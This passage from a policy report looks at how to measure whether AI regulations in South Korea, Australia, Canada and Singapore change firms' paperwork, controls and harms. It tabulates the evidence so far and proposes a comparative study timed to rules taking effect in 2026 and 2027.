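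The confusion makes compliance hard to measure, because a survey needs a list of the companies that must comply, and the hypothetical insurer does not know whether it belongs on that list. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported in November that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, thought it unclear who owes which duties under the Act. Kang also criticised the lack of adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

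The duty of large foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative is much easier to check. By early August only Anthropic had notified the government of one, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026). The science ministry planned to urge others to follow and to meet foreign AI companies before the end of the year. It is unclear how many companies exceed the thresholds, but the ministry evidently believes more than one does. Six months of a binding duty without fines had therefore changed very little, at least among these suppliers.

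A government platform has collected 387 reports of risks from generative AI, such as privacy violations and false information about medicines (박, 2026, *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'*). Operators did not respond to about three in four of the reports that the government forwarded to them, according to data from Han Jun-ho, a member of parliament. Some may have fixed the fault without replying. Judging the Act's effect on the response rate would also require the rate from before January.

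Checking labels directly would be more informative than either count. An inspector could generate an image on each of 200 services, download it, look for the label and repost the image elsewhere to see whether the label remains. In *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, an issue paper for the Korean organisation Startup Alliance, 정 (2026) raises the possibility that labelling will remain a formality and prevent little harm. If most labels disappear when people share the images, that concern is justified even for companies that fully obey the law.

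### Public statements by government agencies

When governments require their own departments to publish documents about AI, outsiders can count how many do. Australian federal agencies had to publish statements about their use of AI by the end of February 2025. Later that year, researchers at the ADM+S Centre searched for statements from 224 agencies. They easily found only 29, and statements that are hard to find do little for the public. A deeper search turned up 101 links, or about 45 percent. Compliance was probably higher than that, because some bodies, such as intelligence agencies, had no duty to publish and others may share a statement.

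Canadian departments must publish the results of their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 federal uses of AI. At the time, the government's portal held fewer than 20 assessments. The difference overstates non-compliance, because many of the 300 uses needed no assessment. The directive that requires assessments covers only decisions about people and exempts systems from before April 2020. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems. Researchers could now use it to work out which systems the directive covers and what share of those have a published assessment.

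Both counts cover only paperwork. A published assessment shows that officials completed the questionnaire, but not whether the person who must make the final decision studies the case or just clicks "approve". Even the paperwork was hard to confirm, though these are binding rules from a government to its own staff. Private companies that follow the same kind of advice voluntarily are unlikely to do more.

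### The approaches compared

| Approach | Paperwork | Controls | Harm | Evidence that the rule caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial supervision, Australia | Most large firms accept that existing standards cover AI | Few had continuous monitoring or tested exit plans in late 2025 | Unclear | Weak: a good inspection, not yet repeated |
| Voluntary guidance, Australia | A third of surveyed organisations had adopted the 2024 standard | Share of practices flat at about 32 percent | Unclear | Weak: repeated survey, but self-reported |
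| Voluntary guidance, Singapore | Case studies from the sandbox | Outside tests of 30 applications | Unclear | Plausible for participants, who volunteered |
| General statute, South Korea | 461 consultations, one representative notified by August | Unclear | Most forwarded reports unanswered | Weak: enforcement paused, no earlier figures |
| Binding rules for public agencies, Canada and Australia | Partial publication | Unclear | Unclear | Moderate for paperwork only |

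The table omits targeted laws because their clearest results so far concern developers, such as DeepSeek's changes under South Korean privacy law, or single disputes, such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. That case provides little evidence of what other airlines do with their chatbots.

### Rules that are too new to judge

Supporters of several of these rules can fairly say that it is too early to expect results. Canada's two bills are not yet law, and neither Australia's duty to disclose automated decisions nor MAS's guidelines have taken effect. APRA's letter is seven months old, so an insurer has had time to give its agent a separate account but hardly enough to renegotiate every supplier contract.

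The South Korean Act's poor results are harder to excuse, because the government itself chose to suspend most enforcement. If companies respond to duties only when a penalty is likely, the pause explains those results, but it also counts against the claim that a binding duty is enough by itself.

Canada's directive and the duties to explain automated decisions in Quebec and South Korea have all applied for more than two years, so their newness does not explain the lack of evidence about their effects. A researcher could now ask a hundred companies in Quebec or South Korea for an explanation and record how many answer properly.

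The quick revision that supporters of voluntary guidance value also makes its effects harder to measure. The National AI Centre replaced the 2024 standard after about 13 months, and IMDA revised its agent framework even sooner. Each revision may well have been an improvement, but an agency that revises its guidance before anyone has measured its effects can always say that the current version needs more time. The agency could avoid this problem by keeping a few measures the same across versions, such as the share of agents that a firm can shut down within a minute.

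### A study that could begin now

Countries' rules take effect in different months of 2026 and 2027, which gives researchers an unusual chance to separate the effects of rules from those of events that alarm firms everywhere at once, like the announcement of Mythos. A rule's effect should appear first where the rule has just begun.

| Date | What begins or ends | Whom it affects | Possible comparison group |
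|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Australia's duty to disclose automated decisions | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million | Smaller businesses, most of them exempt |
| 22 January 2027 at the earliest | End of South Korea's grace period | Operators under the AI Basic Act | Similar services in Japan, whose AI act has no penalties |
| 1 May 2027 | OSFI's guideline on model risk | Canada's federally supervised financial firms | Credit unions under provincial supervision |
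| 7 October 2027 | MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management | Singapore's financial institutions | Singapore companies outside finance |

Researchers could choose 50 financial firms and 50 other companies in each of the four countries and measure the same things every six months. For paperwork, they would read privacy policies and public statements. Web archives preserve many old pages, so researchers could reconstruct the Australian baseline even if the study began after 10 December. For controls, they would pose as customers, ask for a human review and record whether a person responded. They would also ask each firm when it last tested its shutdown procedure and how many of its agents have their own accounts.

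Detecting a change in harm takes far more data than detecting a change in firms' controls. If a rule doubled the share of firms with a given control from 30 to 60 percent, a sample of about 42 firms before the rule and 42 after would be enough to detect the change by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change). If the rule instead halved the share of rejected claims that were wrongly rejected, from 2 to 1 percent, reviewers would have to reassess about 2,300 rejected claims from each period. At ten minutes a claim, that is nearly 400 hours of work per period. Only insurers and their supervisors have the claim files, so APRA or MAS would have to take part.

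South Korea offers the clearest test of the effect of enforcement, because the duties will stay the same when the grace period ends and only the likelihood of a penalty will change. Inspectors could check the labels on the same 200 services in early January and again in July. If the ministry extends the grace period, the second check will show how much labels change without the threat of a fine.

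Some of the tools for measuring what deployers do already exist. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) draws on a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium Australian businesses. That survey could include a few questions about agents for businesses above and below the A$3 million threshold. PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's privacy regulator has completed a new round of checks on how organisations use AI. A privacy regulator elsewhere could inspect a similar number of companies each year and publish the counts.

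The design could understate the guidelines' effect in two ways. MAS announced the guidelines a year in advance, so careful banks will start work long before October 2027, and a baseline from September would miss much of the resulting improvement. Improvements may also spread to the comparison group through shared vendors. The researchers should therefore ask vendors when they introduced each control and which customers had asked for it.
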